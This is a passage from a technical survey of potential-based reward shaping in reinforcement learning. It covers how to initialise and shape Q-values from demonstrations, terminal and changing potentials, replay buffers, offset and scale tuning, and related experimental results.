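Using the potential only to initialise the Q-table leaves the rewards unchanged, so the greedy rule needs no correction. The potential is just a first guess at the Q-values, and each update of an entry multiplies the weight of that guess by 1 − α. With enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the task's own Q-values from any starting table. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends initialising the table instead of altering the rewards.

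Because of this equivalence, results about initial Q-values also apply to shaping. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks in which the agent has to find a goal. If the initial values are below the true ones, finding the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If the initial values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because when an action turns out worse than its initial value, the agent moves on to something it hasn't tried. When the only task reward is 1 at the goal, a potential from demonstrations starts demonstrated pairs at 1, at or above their true value, and undemonstrated pairs at 0, at or below theirs. The agent therefore tries the expert's actions readily but relies mostly on random exploration to find others.

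A neural network has no table entries to fill in. A designer could train it to output Φ before learning starts, but Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, point out that gradient descent is sensitive to its starting point, so the equivalence may not hold. For such cases Brys and colleagues suggest Q-value reuse, which Taylor, Stone and Liu published in 2007. The program keeps an existing function fixed, learns a second function, and uses the sum of the two as its Q-value. If the fixed function is Φ, the error in this sum is the grouped expression in the proof above. Q-value reuse is then the same computation as shaping with the biased rule, for networks as well as tables.

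### Initialising and shaping at once

A designer can also do both, starting the table at Φ and adding the shaping reward. By the same induction, a shaped agent that uses the biased rule and starts its table at Φ instead of 0 behaves like an unshaped agent whose table starts at 2Φ, so the initial guidance doubles.

According to Brys and colleagues, the combination is useful in practice because the agent can quickly lose the initial bias and shaping helps maintain it. Under the biased rule, the extra persistence comes entirely from the larger starting value. If an entry's target stays fixed and the learning rate is 0.1, a doubled initial value takes about seven more updates to decay to the same level.

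Under the plain rule, the combination's failure is harder to notice. The table starts at Φ, so the agent initially follows the expert. As learning proceeds, the entries approach Q − Φ, and in the example above they end at 0 for the expert's action and 0.9 for the alternative. A designer who looked only at the start of the learning curve would conclude that the method worked.

Brys and colleagues (2015) cite the 2003 invariance result for state-action potentials, and they use the potential for both initialisation and shaping in Cart Pole. But they don't state the biased rule or say that the agent adds Φ to its learned values when it acts, so we can only infer whether their program did this. If it didn't, the measured gains in learning speed are still valid, but the invariance result doesn't guarantee that the Cart Pole agents were converging to an optimal policy. This uncertainty doesn't affect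 the reported Mario experiments, which used only initialisation.

Brys and colleagues also mention that doing both worked less well in Mario than initialising only, and note that an incomplete state description can cause abnormal behaviour there. The weaker result could also have come from a missing correction or the doubled guidance, but the published information is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

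### Look-back advice

Sometimes the designer can't change how the agent chooses actions, for instance because a software library handles that step internally. For such cases Wiewiora and colleagues developed a second way of converting a potential into reward, now known as look-back advice:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋) / γ

Here (s₋, a₋) is the previous state-action pair. The first step of an episode has no previous pair, so the program uses 0 for its potential. At γ = 0.9, joining a demonstrated path now brings +1, staying on it −0.11 and leaving it −1.11. The program can compute the reward as soon as the agent has chosen its current action, without waiting for the next one.

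From any step onwards, these rewards telescope to −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, which doesn't depend on the current action. They therefore subtract the same amount from the value of every available action, so the ranking doesn't change and the plain greedy rule should suffice.

An ordinary Q-table, however, doesn't record how the agent arrived in a state. Each entry averages over the arrivals that preceded that action, so the shift is the same for two actions only if the agent tried them after the same mix of arrivals. Suppose the agent took an action worth 1.0 only after arriving by demonstrated steps, and an action worth 0.9 only after arriving by undemonstrated ones. The table then shows 1.0 − 1.11 = −0.11 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the agent chooses the worse action. Look-back advice is therefore restricted to on-policy learning, in which the agent learns about the policy it uses to act.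 If that policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the mix of arrivals is the same for every action.

There is no general proof that an agent learning Q-values from look-back advice converges to an optimal policy. One obstacle arises when two actions in a state lead to the same next state and are equally good, but the expert took only one of them. The expert's action brings a shaping reward of 1, followed by −1.11 on the next step, and these add up to 0 after discounting. The other action brings 0 on both steps. An agent that learns from complete returns therefore values the two actions equally.

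One-step Sarsa does not, because it learns a single value for the next state and action, which averages the later penalty over both ways of arriving there. If the agent uses each action half the time, that average is about −0.56, or −0.5 after discounting. The expert's action then gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. This advantage of 1 is permanent, so the agent would still prefer the expert's action even if the other were somewhat better. Look-ahead advice does not have this flaw, because each potential in its shaping reward belongs to a state-action pair whose value the update uses.

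### Potentials finer than the Q-function

The biased rule is correct only if the learned values converge to Q − Φ, which requires a Q-function detailed enough to reproduce the potential. Many agents use coarser Q-functions, such as a table that divides each state variable into intervals and stores one set of values for all the states in a cell.

Suppose a cell covers two states, A and B, that the agent visits equally often. The expert went right only in A, so the potential of "right" is 1 in A and 0 in B. In both states, the true value of "right" is 0.5 and that of "up", which the expert never took, is 0.7. Under shaping, the value of "right" should be −0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, but the table has a single entry for both states, so the learned value is the average, 0. The biased rule then adds the exact potential to this average. In A, "right" scores 1.0 and ranks above "up", which scores 0.7,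 although "right" is the worse action. In B, "right" scores 0 and ranks below "up".

The difference between the potential and its average over the cell remains, in this case +0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. More training cannot remove this difference, so the error is permanent if the expert was wrong. If the expert was right, the difference is useful because it lets the agent act differently in two states that share a cell in its table. Wiewiora makes a related suggestion, that shaping may benefit agents with a restricted representation of the state because the potential can be any function of the state.

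Initialisation avoids this problem but loses the detail. The table can store only the average potential for the cell, 0.5, and later updates replace it. The agent in the example would end up correctly choosing "up" in both states.

The leftover depends on the width of the Gaussians. With ten equal intervals per variable, moving across one interval changes the potential by at most about 0.14 at a variance of 0.2, but by up to 0.56 at a variance of 0.01. Narrow potentials therefore need a finer Q-function. In Cart Pole, Brys and colleagues combined 16 overlapping grids of this kind, which together are much finer than any single grid.

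### Actor-critic methods

Many current algorithms don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. Actor-critic methods, for example, train two functions together, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. In these methods, the actor's training has to include the correction.

The simplest case is an actor that always outputs the same action for a given state. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* uses TD3, an algorithm of this type for continuous actions, and trains the actor to maximise the critic's value plus the potential. This is the biased greedy rule, except that the actor improves gradually instead of searching through a list of actions. According to the paper, a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrations may create local optima, where gradual improvement can get stuck, and avoiding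 them requires tuning how smooth the potential is.

Other actors assign a probability to each action, which some tasks require. If two states look identical to the agent but need different actions, the best policy may be to choose at random. The biased greedy rule cannot produce a random policy because it always returns a single action. Xiao and colleagues therefore put the correction into the actor's training signal.

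The analysis starts with REINFORCE, which updates the policy after each episode, making each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. With look-ahead advice, the return after action a in state s changes by −Φ(s, a), plus a term for the final pair if its potential isn't zero. This biases the training signal against demonstrated actions. Undoing this change removes the bias, but it also removes the advice, leaving ordinary REINFORCE.

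Actor-critic methods can benefit because they learn from estimates before the episode ends. Let V(s) be the critic's estimate of the shaped return from state s. After each step the program computes

δ = r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic learns from δ and the actor from δ + Φ(s, a). Once the critic is accurate, V(s′) is lower than the true value by the average potential of the actions the policy takes in s′. On average this cancels the term γΦ(s′, a′), so the advice no longer affects the actor. Early in training, the critic has not yet learned this offset, so the actor gets extra credit for reaching states in which it then acts as the expert did. Training the actor on δ alone, without adding Φ(s, a), pushes the policy away from the expert's actions, which is also how the plain greedy rule fails.

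Xiao and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for this scheme, assuming a critic that is linear in its features and an actor that learns more slowly than the critic. Wherever training converges, the slope of the task return with respect to the actor's parameters is at most a constant times the critic's error. If the critic is accurate, small changes to the policy can therefore barely improve it, though a very different policy might still be better. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to several agents learning together and shows that their learned policies are also locally optimal in the original game.

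For look-back advice, Xiao and colleagues leave the actor's update unchanged. They show that the offset from the previous action depends only on how the agent reached the state, and that its average effect on the training signal is zero.

They compared the schemes in two tasks, using hand-written potentials instead of demonstrations. The first was a 10 × 10 grid with a row of puddle that the agent had to jump over, where each jump succeeded 20% of the time. An agent with look-back advice learned to reach the goal in about 25 episodes, against 125 without advice. Look-ahead advice helped in the first few episodes but then took about as long as no advice. In the second task, a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, the potential was 1 whenever the agent pushed in the direction the car was already moving. The share of ten runs that learned to reach the goal was:

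| Method | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10% |
| Potential over states (the car's position) | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice | 40% |
| Look-back advice | 100% |

The potential over states did poorly because it penalised backing away from the goal, which the car has to do to build up speed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that depending on the next action hurts look-ahead advice, because a bad next action can make a good current one look bad.

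Part of look-back advice's lead may also come from the leftover bonus seen in the Sarsa example. The critic in these experiments also uses one-step updates and doesn't record how the agent arrived at a state, so it can spread the later penalty over several arrivals and leave the recommended action with a lasting bonus. Both potentials recommended good actions, so such a bonus would have helped. Xiao and colleagues did not test misleading potentials, which would show whether the agent can still learn to overrule the advice.

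## Handling episode ends, new demonstrations and stored experience

The guarantees so far assume that the potential is zero at every terminal state and stays fixed throughout training. A similarity-based potential can easily be nonzero at a terminal state, and adding demonstrations partway through training changes the potential.

### Why terminal potentials must be zero

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where the agent's actions end the episode, so it can favour one ending over another. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent keeps this bonus because no later step subtracts the last state's potential.

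Suppose a maze has two exits and γ = 1. Leaving by exit A gives a true return of 1.0 and leaving by exit B gives 0.8, but the expert always used B. The potential is the similarity to the nearest recorded state, with a variance of 0.01. Exit B is 0.084 away from the nearest recorded state and gets a potential of 0.7. Exit A is 0.18 away and gets 0.2. Leaving out the common term −Φ(s₀), the returns are:

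| Exit | True return | Terminal potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with terminal potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

B is the better exit under the shaped reward, so an agent that learns perfectly will choose it. The leftover term works as a permanent bonus for finishing where the expert finished.

Grześ (2017) gives a more extreme case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. One terminal state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the terminal potential Φ(s_N) to 0 fixes this.

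Grześ had earlier proposed fixing this by giving no shaping reward on the final step. The problem remains, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between exits. With a terminal potential of zero, the final step instead subtracts the whole potential of the state before it. An agent that enters exit B from a state with a potential of 0.9 gets 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 on that step. The subtraction cancels a bonus the agent has already received, so it doesn't penalize the agent for finishing.

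If γ = 1 and every episode eventually ends, giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential is harmless too. With discounting, a positive terminal potential rewards ending an episode early, even by failing. At γ = 0.9, for example, a terminal potential of 1 adds 0.59 to the return of a five-step episode but only 0.35 to that of a ten-step one. For the same reason, a designer who adds a constant to the potential has to leave the terminal states at zero.

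A similarity potential doesn't satisfy this rule by itself. Brys and colleagues define their potential by distance to the demonstrations, with no exception for terminal states. In Cart Pole, suppose the pole has fallen to the edge of the scaled range for its angle, and the other three variables match a demonstrated state with the pole upright. The distance is 0.5, so at σ = 0.2 the potential is still 0.54. The Cart Pole tests used γ = 1, so this leftover potential would not shrink however long the episode lasted.

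Behboudian and colleagues point out that potentials over state-action pairs need the same exception. A terminal state has no next action, but a carelessly written program may select one anyway and look up its potential. The program should also use the environment's end-of-episode signal rather than the state vector, because when Mario dies, his six variables may have values that also occur in the middle of a level.

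### Time limits

Many training programs cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Grześ treats the state where this happens as terminal for that episode only. The state has zero potential at the end of that episode but keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it in other episodes.

This rule assumes that the program also assigns the last state a value of zero. If the time limit is only a convenience and not part of the task, the program may instead bootstrap, which means adding γ times its estimate of the last state's value. Shaping lowers that estimate by the state's potential, so the shaping reward has to include that potential to make up the difference.

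The program must therefore either keep both the bootstrapped value and the final potential or drop both. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the last state has a potential of 1. If the program bootstraps but sets the potential to zero, the learning target is 0.9 too low. Keeping the potential without bootstrapping makes the target 0.9 too high, which rewards the agent for being near a demonstration when time runs out.

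Some planning algorithms use the leftover term on purpose. They search only a few steps ahead and use the potential of the last state they reach in place of the rewards beyond it. Grześ cites a proof that policy invariance then holds only in the limit of infinite search depth.

### Adding demonstrations during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential over states can change during learning without changing the optimal policies. The shaping reward becomes

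F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_old is the potential function in use when the agent arrives in s, and Φ_new is the one in use when it arrives in s′. Each step then subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added, so the sum still telescopes to −Φ(s₀), computed with the potential function in use at the start.

For the result to hold, the potential may depend on the state and the time but not on the action. It must be bounded in a task that never ends, and zero at terminal states in an episodic task. The task reward and transition probabilities must not change, and the agent must choose actions by the differences between their Q-values. Bahrpeyma adds that the program must calculate each potential from information it has when the agent arrives in the state, not from data it collects later.

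Devlin and Kudenko tested this invariance with potentials that never settled. In a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, the agent got −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Whenever the agent entered a state, the program gave that state a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents with either kind of shaping learned the 41-step route, so invariance held in practice even when the guidance was useless or misleading, but they took longer than agents without shaping.

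Adding demonstrations during training causes a much milder problem. The designer can use the version of the similarity potential that leaves out the action. Suppose the agent arrived in a state when its potential was 0.2, and a new demonstration then raises that potential to 0.9. The shaping reward on the next step must subtract 0.2, because subtracting 0.9 would take away 0.7 that the agent never received. A program can avoid this error by saving each arrival potential for the next step, or by adding demonstrations only between episodes.

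Because the potential uses the maximum similarity, a new demonstration can raise potentials but never lower them. Raising a state's potential from 0.2 to 0.9 has the same effect as adding 0.7 to the value of every action there, by the same algebra as for initial Q-values. Actions that lead to the state soon look better, so the agent goes there more often. It then tends to try each action in turn, because learning gradually removes the extra 0.7 from the actions it has tried but not from the others. The new demonstration therefore encourages exploration around the expert's path.

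Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no initial Q-table can reproduce this behaviour, because the table would have to contain future changes. A designer who wants to add demonstrations later therefore can't rely on initialisation alone.

The 2015 potential scores actions, and changing such a potential raises a further problem, which the section on learning a second value function covers. If the changes eventually stop, a tabular Q-learning agent that uses the biased greedy rule with the current potential still converges, given enough exploration, because after the last change it is learning a fixed shaped task from an unusual initial Q-table.

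### Stored experience

Many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so each environment step contributes to many updates. If the stored reward includes shaping, it reflects the potential when the transition was recorded.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent once moved around among several states that all had a potential of 0.2. A new demonstration has since raised their potentials to 0.9. The program could compute the shaping reward for each of those stored steps in three ways:

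| Potentials used | Shaping reward per step | Value of moving around there forever |
|---|---|---|
| Old for both states | 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Current for both states | 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.9 |
| Old for departure, current for arrival | 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61 | 6.1 |

With mixed potentials, moving around in this area forever is worth 6.1, far more than a goal reward of 1. This error can occur if a program saves Φ(s) with each transition to avoid recomputing it, but recalculates Φ(s′) during training.

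Devlin and Kudenko's rule also combines an old departure potential with a new arrival potential, but only for the step during which the potential changed. The shaping reward for the next step subtracts the new, higher value. In the replay buffer, every stored step includes the increase and no later step subtracts it, so the telescoping argument fails.

Recomputing both terms with the current potential is safe in a different sense, because each version of the potential defines a fixed shaping problem with the same optimal policies as the original task. As Bahrpeyma explains, a program that recomputes the rewards after every change is solving a sequence of these problems, not the single changing problem that Devlin and Kudenko analysed. The Q-values have to shift from Q − Φ_old to Q − Φ_new each time, and neither theorem covers how well a neural network makes this adjustment.

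Leaving the recorded rewards unchanged also preserves the telescoping sum along each original episode, but a random sample then contains rewards from several versions of the potential, and the network has to fit all of them at once. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options. Recomputing both terms seems preferable when a designer adds a few demonstrations during a long run, because the potential stays fixed for a long time after each change. With recomputation, the buffer needs to store only the task reward, the two states, the action and whether the episode ended.

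*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Müller and Kudenko (2026), shows how easily the two guarantees get confused. Their program learns a potential from a model that compares two images and picks the one closer to the goal. It sets the potential to zero at terminal states and recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each update of the potential. They cite the 2012 theorem to support policy invariance, but Bahrpeyma regards the claim as unverified because the description doesn't make clear how the program recomputes the two terms. The most natural reading is that it recomputes both, in which case the 1999 theorem applies to each version of the potential separately.

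Algorithms that learn from several steps at once must use the same potential for all of those steps. The discounted shaping rewards over n steps then add up to γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t). If the potential changes and the program recomputes only some of the rewards, the potentials in between no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set points in training and emptying the buffer each time, which avoids mixing versions but discards experience.

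### Partial observation

The convergence results for Q-learning assume that the state vector contains everything relevant to what happens next. Brys and colleagues note that their Mario setup was not Markovian. Its six state variables leave out the terrain, for example. A time limit causes the same problem if the vector doesn't include the time remaining.

The telescoping sum doesn't depend on the Markov property. If the potential is a function of what the agent observes, the shaping rewards still add up to minus the potential of the first observation, and complete policies keep their ranking. But Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best of them, with or without shaping. Each entry in the Q-table averages over situations that look alike to the agent, and how often each situation occurs depends on how the agent behaves. Since shaping changes the agent's early behaviour, it can also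 change which policy the agent settles on, for better or worse.

One remedy is to give the agent memory, for example by including recent observations in the state vector. Another is to use a belief state, which lists the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. Bahrpeyma notes that a fixed potential over belief states counts as ordinary fixed shaping, and the guarantee applies to the task as described by those beliefs.

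### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each one depends on the others' policies. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. This holds even if the potentials change over time or differ between agents. But shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

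Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The agents could earn 10 by coordinating, lose 10 by failing to coordinate, or take a safe option worth 5. Without shaping, they learned the best joint policy in fewer than 10% of runs. Random, constantly changing potentials increased that share by changing how the agents explored. The agents never settled on the losing outcome, even when its potential was always between 35 and 50 and all others were between 0 and 15.

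Grześ shows that in a similar two-step game, heading for the losing outcome becomes a new equilibrium if that terminal state keeps a large enough potential.

### Tests for an implementation

- Add up the shaping rewards over complete test episodes, discounting with the agent's own γ. Include episodes that end in success, in failure and at a time limit. The total should be −Φ(s₀), or −Φ(s₀, a₀) for look-ahead advice. If the program bootstraps at the time limit, the total for a potential over states should be γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).
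- For a potential over states, add a demonstration in the middle of a test episode. The total should still be −Φ(s₀), using the potential from before the addition.
- Store a transition from a non-terminal state to itself, add a demonstration close to that state, and have the program recompute the reward. The shaping part should be (γ − 1)Φ(s) under the current potential. A similarity potential is never negative, so a positive result means that the program has mixed two versions.
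- If the algorithm uses returns over n steps, check that their shaping part equals γⁿΦ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t) after the program has recomputed the stored rewards.
- Train the agent in a small maze with a known shortest route, using random potentials over states as Devlin and Kudenko did. It may learn slowly, but it should find the route.
- Search the logs for cases in which the same state vector and action had different results. In a deterministic environment, any such case means that the vector lacks relevant information.
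- Log the task reward and the shaping reward separately. If the program rescales rewards during training, check how the relative size of the two changes, since Bahrpeyma warns that rescaling their sum can alter it.

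## Setting how widely and how strongly demonstrations guide the agent

A program can pass all of these tests and still learn slowly, because its learning speed also depends on four design choices. The width σ sets how far each demonstrated action's influence spreads. The scale multiplies the whole potential, so that its peak is, say, 10 instead of 1. The offset is a constant added to the potential everywhere except at terminal states. The designer can also use the potential to initialise the Q-values, to shape the reward, or both. Brys and colleagues kept the scale at 1, chose their parameters by hand after preliminary experiments, and concluded that the technique is "not yet an off-the-shelf solution".

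All these settings preserve the optimal policy, but they change how long the agent takes to find it and how it behaves while learning. Brys and Taylor call this shaping's "hidden tuning problem": most papers tune the potential heavily beforehand and leave the experience spent on tuning out of their learning curves.

### The cost of a bad demonstration

Suppose the expert took an action whose true value is 0, and the Q-table starts at the potential. At a learning rate of 0.1, 0.9ⁿ of the initial value remains after n updates.

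| Initial value | Updates needed to fall below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 66 |

Making the potential ten times larger adds only about 22 updates, but the agent has to make them for each misleading state-action pair. At a learning rate of 0.01, as in the Mario tests, the increase is about 230 updates per pair.

The width of the similarity function determines how many state-action pairs a bad demonstration makes misleading. For example, a table might divide a square state space with two scaled variables into 10 × 10 cells, with one bad demonstration in the middle. At a variance of 0.2, the bad action has a potential above 0.5 in about 85% of the square, so the agent has about 85 entries to correct. At a variance of 0.01, it has about four entries to correct.

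These figures are optimistic because they assume a fixed learning target of 0. If the expert paused, the demonstrated action leaves the agent where it is, so each update's target includes γ times the same inflated value. At γ = 0.99, the entry shrinks by only 0.1% per update and takes 2,302 updates to fall below 0.1, unless the agent finds something better first.

The agent can also be slow to find a better action. A misleading value that decays towards 0 never drops below the starting value of 0 for untried actions, so the agent finds the right action only by exploring at random. If it chooses randomly among four actions 5% of the time, it tries a particular alternative about once in 80 visits to the state.

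### Choosing the width

It is easier to think about a distance than a variance. If a demonstrated action should still get half its full potential at distance r, the variance has to be

σ = r² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 r²

For r = 0.1, this gives σ = 0.007. The σ of 0.2 used in Cart Pole corresponds to r = 0.53, more than half the range of a variable.

The right width also depends on the number of state variables. Two random points in a space of d scaled variables have an average squared distance of d/6. At σ = 0.2, the similarity at that distance is 0.43 for two variables, 0.19 for four and 0.02 for ten. A designer who adds variables should therefore increase σ roughly in proportion, or the demonstrations will guide the agent only in states very close to the recorded ones.

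To judge whether the width σ is large enough, the designer can let an untrained agent explore and record the potentials of its actions. If nearly all are close to 0, the potential is too narrow to help where the agent needs guidance. The designer can also leave out one demonstration and check how often the expert's action has the highest potential. This tests the distance measure but not the width, because σ doesn't affect which action ranks first.

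### Choosing the scale

The scale of the potential matters only relative to the task reward. A potential that peaks at 1 guides the agent strongly if the reward for reaching the goal is 1, but hardly at all if it is 1,000.

Müller and Kudenko derive bounds on the potential for tasks with a goal reward. Entering the goal from state s gives the agent the goal reward minus Φ(s), because the terminal potential is zero. If Φ(s) is larger than the goal reward, the agent's first success earns a negative reward. When Q-values start at zero, the potential should therefore stay below the goal reward. It should also stay above the reward for an ordinary step, so that ending an episode in failure is penalized. Their later work on image comparisons used a maximum potential of 0.9 for a goal reward of 1.

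A similarity potential reaches 1 at the last demonstrated pair, so at a scale of 1 the combined reward for the step into the goal would be 0. Multiplying the potential by 0.9 is a simple precaution. In tasks where every step has the same reward, such as −1 until the episode ends, no scale satisfies both bounds.

Using the potential for both initialisation and shaping doubles it, so the choice between initialisation, shaping and both is largely a choice of scale. The simplest approach is to use only one, usually initialisation for a table and shaping for a neural network, and adjust the scale explicitly.

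### Why a constant offset matters

Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential changes the return of every policy by −c, so it cannot affect which policy is best. However, it changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)c and the reward for the step into a terminal state by −c.

Müller and Kudenko showed why this matters early in training. Suppose all Q-values start at Q₀. The first update raises an action's value if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if the reward is below that. Ideally, only steps to a higher potential would raise the value. But if every step has a reward of −1 before shaping and Q₀ is 0, even a step to a higher potential usually lowers it, and the agent tries every other action before repeating that one. If Q₀ is too low, any action's value rises when the agent tries it, so the agent keeps repeating whichever action it tried first.

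The remedy is to choose the offset so that each ordinary step's reward changes by

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The corresponding constant is c = −b / (1 − γ). By the equivalence with initial Q-values, the agent then behaves as if its table had started at Φ + r/(1 − γ). The second term is the value of receiving the ordinary reward forever, a sensible guess for an agent that has never seen the goal.

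A first experiment used the ideal potential, the best return available from each state, in a 25 × 25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked, but performance took a long time to settle because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. A slightly pessimistic start solved this. (Müller and Kudenko give its value as 0.01, though their reasoning calls for one just below zero.)

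They then varied b in four settings. The grid tests used Q-learning with γ = 0.95, five runs per setting and a potential based on the distance to the goal. Cart Pole and Mountain Car used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. The potential rewarded a small pole angle in Cart Pole and a high speed in Mountain Car.

| Task | Reward per step | b according to the formula | Result |
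|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with goal reward | 0 | −0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on Q₀ | Only the matching b converged within 250,000 steps |
| Grid with step cost | −1 | 0.95, 1 or 1.05, depending on Q₀ | The matching b learned very quickly in some runs and not at all in others |
| Cart Pole | +1 | about −1 | 0 and below beat no shaping; above 0, performance was close to zero |
| Mountain Car | −1 | about 1 | Only 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 did best |

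The failures all come from the shaping reward at the end of an episode. At γ = 0.95, setting b to 1 lowers the non-terminal potentials by 20, and the agent gets those 20 back all at once when the episode ends. Müller and Kudenko treated the time limit as an ending too, so some agents in the grid kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. Bootstrapping at the time limit would remove the reward for timing out. In Cart Pole, setting b to 1 would give the agent a shaping reward of about 100 for dropping the pole.

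The tests cover only small tasks, and the grid potential gave perfect guidance, which demonstrations rarely do. Still, the DQN results show that the offset can determine whether a deep reinforcement-learning agent learns at all. Bahrpeyma recommends tuning both the offset and the scale.

The formula gives an offset of 0 for a similarity potential with a sparse goal reward and a value table initialized to zeros. A positive offset makes the agent more willing to try alternatives to the expert's actions, because it initially overestimates the value of every action. This slows learning when the demonstrations are good and speeds it up when they are bad.

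### Small steps towards a demonstration

Müller and Kudenko also describe a limit that no offset removes. When the potential is positive and changes continuously, a small enough improvement still brings a negative shaping reward. An increase of δ gives γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.9 and a current potential of 0.9, the next state's potential must be more than 0.1 higher to produce a positive reward. Negative potentials have the opposite flaw, because they reward moves to states with slightly lower potential.

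For a Gaussian potential over states, this links the width to the discount factor. Suppose the agent moves 0.02 per step, straight towards the nearest demonstrated state. The shaping reward is positive only if it starts further away than:

| Discount factor | Variance 0.2 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | any distance |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.06 |

At a variance of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, almost every step towards the demonstration brings a penalty. Standing still or moving away brings a larger one, so the actions are still ranked correctly, but the agent has to try them all to learn the ranking. The 2015 potential is less affected by this problem because it directly compares actions within the same state.

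Müller and Kudenko fix this by using an exponential function of the original potential, so that the smallest rewarded improvement no longer depends on the current potential. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, the original potential has to rise by about 0.015 for the agent to be rewarded. Multiplying the exponential potential by a constant doesn't change this threshold, so the designer can still keep the potential below the goal reward.

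### An unchanged optimum with very different learning

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested whether shaping that preserves the optimal policy also preserves or improves learning. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around itself. It learned with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm.

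The potential was minus the remaining distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. One version measured straight-line distance and the other the shortest path around obstacles. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their comparisons in advance. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
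|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential clearly helped with lava, although with the larger view its lead over no shaping was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Agents without shaping mostly failed there because they couldn't find the opening, and this potential leads them straight through it. With a wall and a 5 × 5 view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning. The shortest-path average was even lower, but it varied too much between runs for the difference to be significant.

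Shaping also led the agent into lava more often early in training. With the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Because these potentials are negative and the terminal potential is zero, entering lava gives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for entering lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode either way, so lava is never the best choice, but an inexperienced agent hasn't learned this yet. A similarity potential over states is never negative, so falling into lava next to a demonstrated path would give a penalty instead. On a physical robot, this difference could matter more than learning speed.

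The low average for the shortest-path potential with a wall and a 5 × 5 view comes from three runs that got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the potential's offset was the cause. With a negative potential, each step spent standing still brings a small positive reward, and the episodes that timed out had indeed collected more undiscounted reward than the successful ones. But when they raised the potential by 1, which turned this reward into a penalty, two of ten new runs still failed. The cause is unknown. The critic may be unable to learn the shift in values from such a small view, or PPO's reward normalisation may distort the shaping.

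In a control experiment, agents received a reward for each step of progress but no penalty for retreating. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs.

The study used one algorithm with fixed settings on two small tasks, and its potentials came from a map rather than demonstrations. The two potentials differed only in how they measured distance, so the results still support measuring similarity along routes the agent can travel.

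Even an ideal potential may not help. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO agents on a broker-trader game with a known solution, using the exact optimal value function as the potential. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of five shaped agents beat their unshaped counterparts. Shaping also increased the step-to-step variation in rewards by about 75%. In *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a worse policy and another collapse to a policy that was safe but earned nothing.

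### Learning with several scales at once

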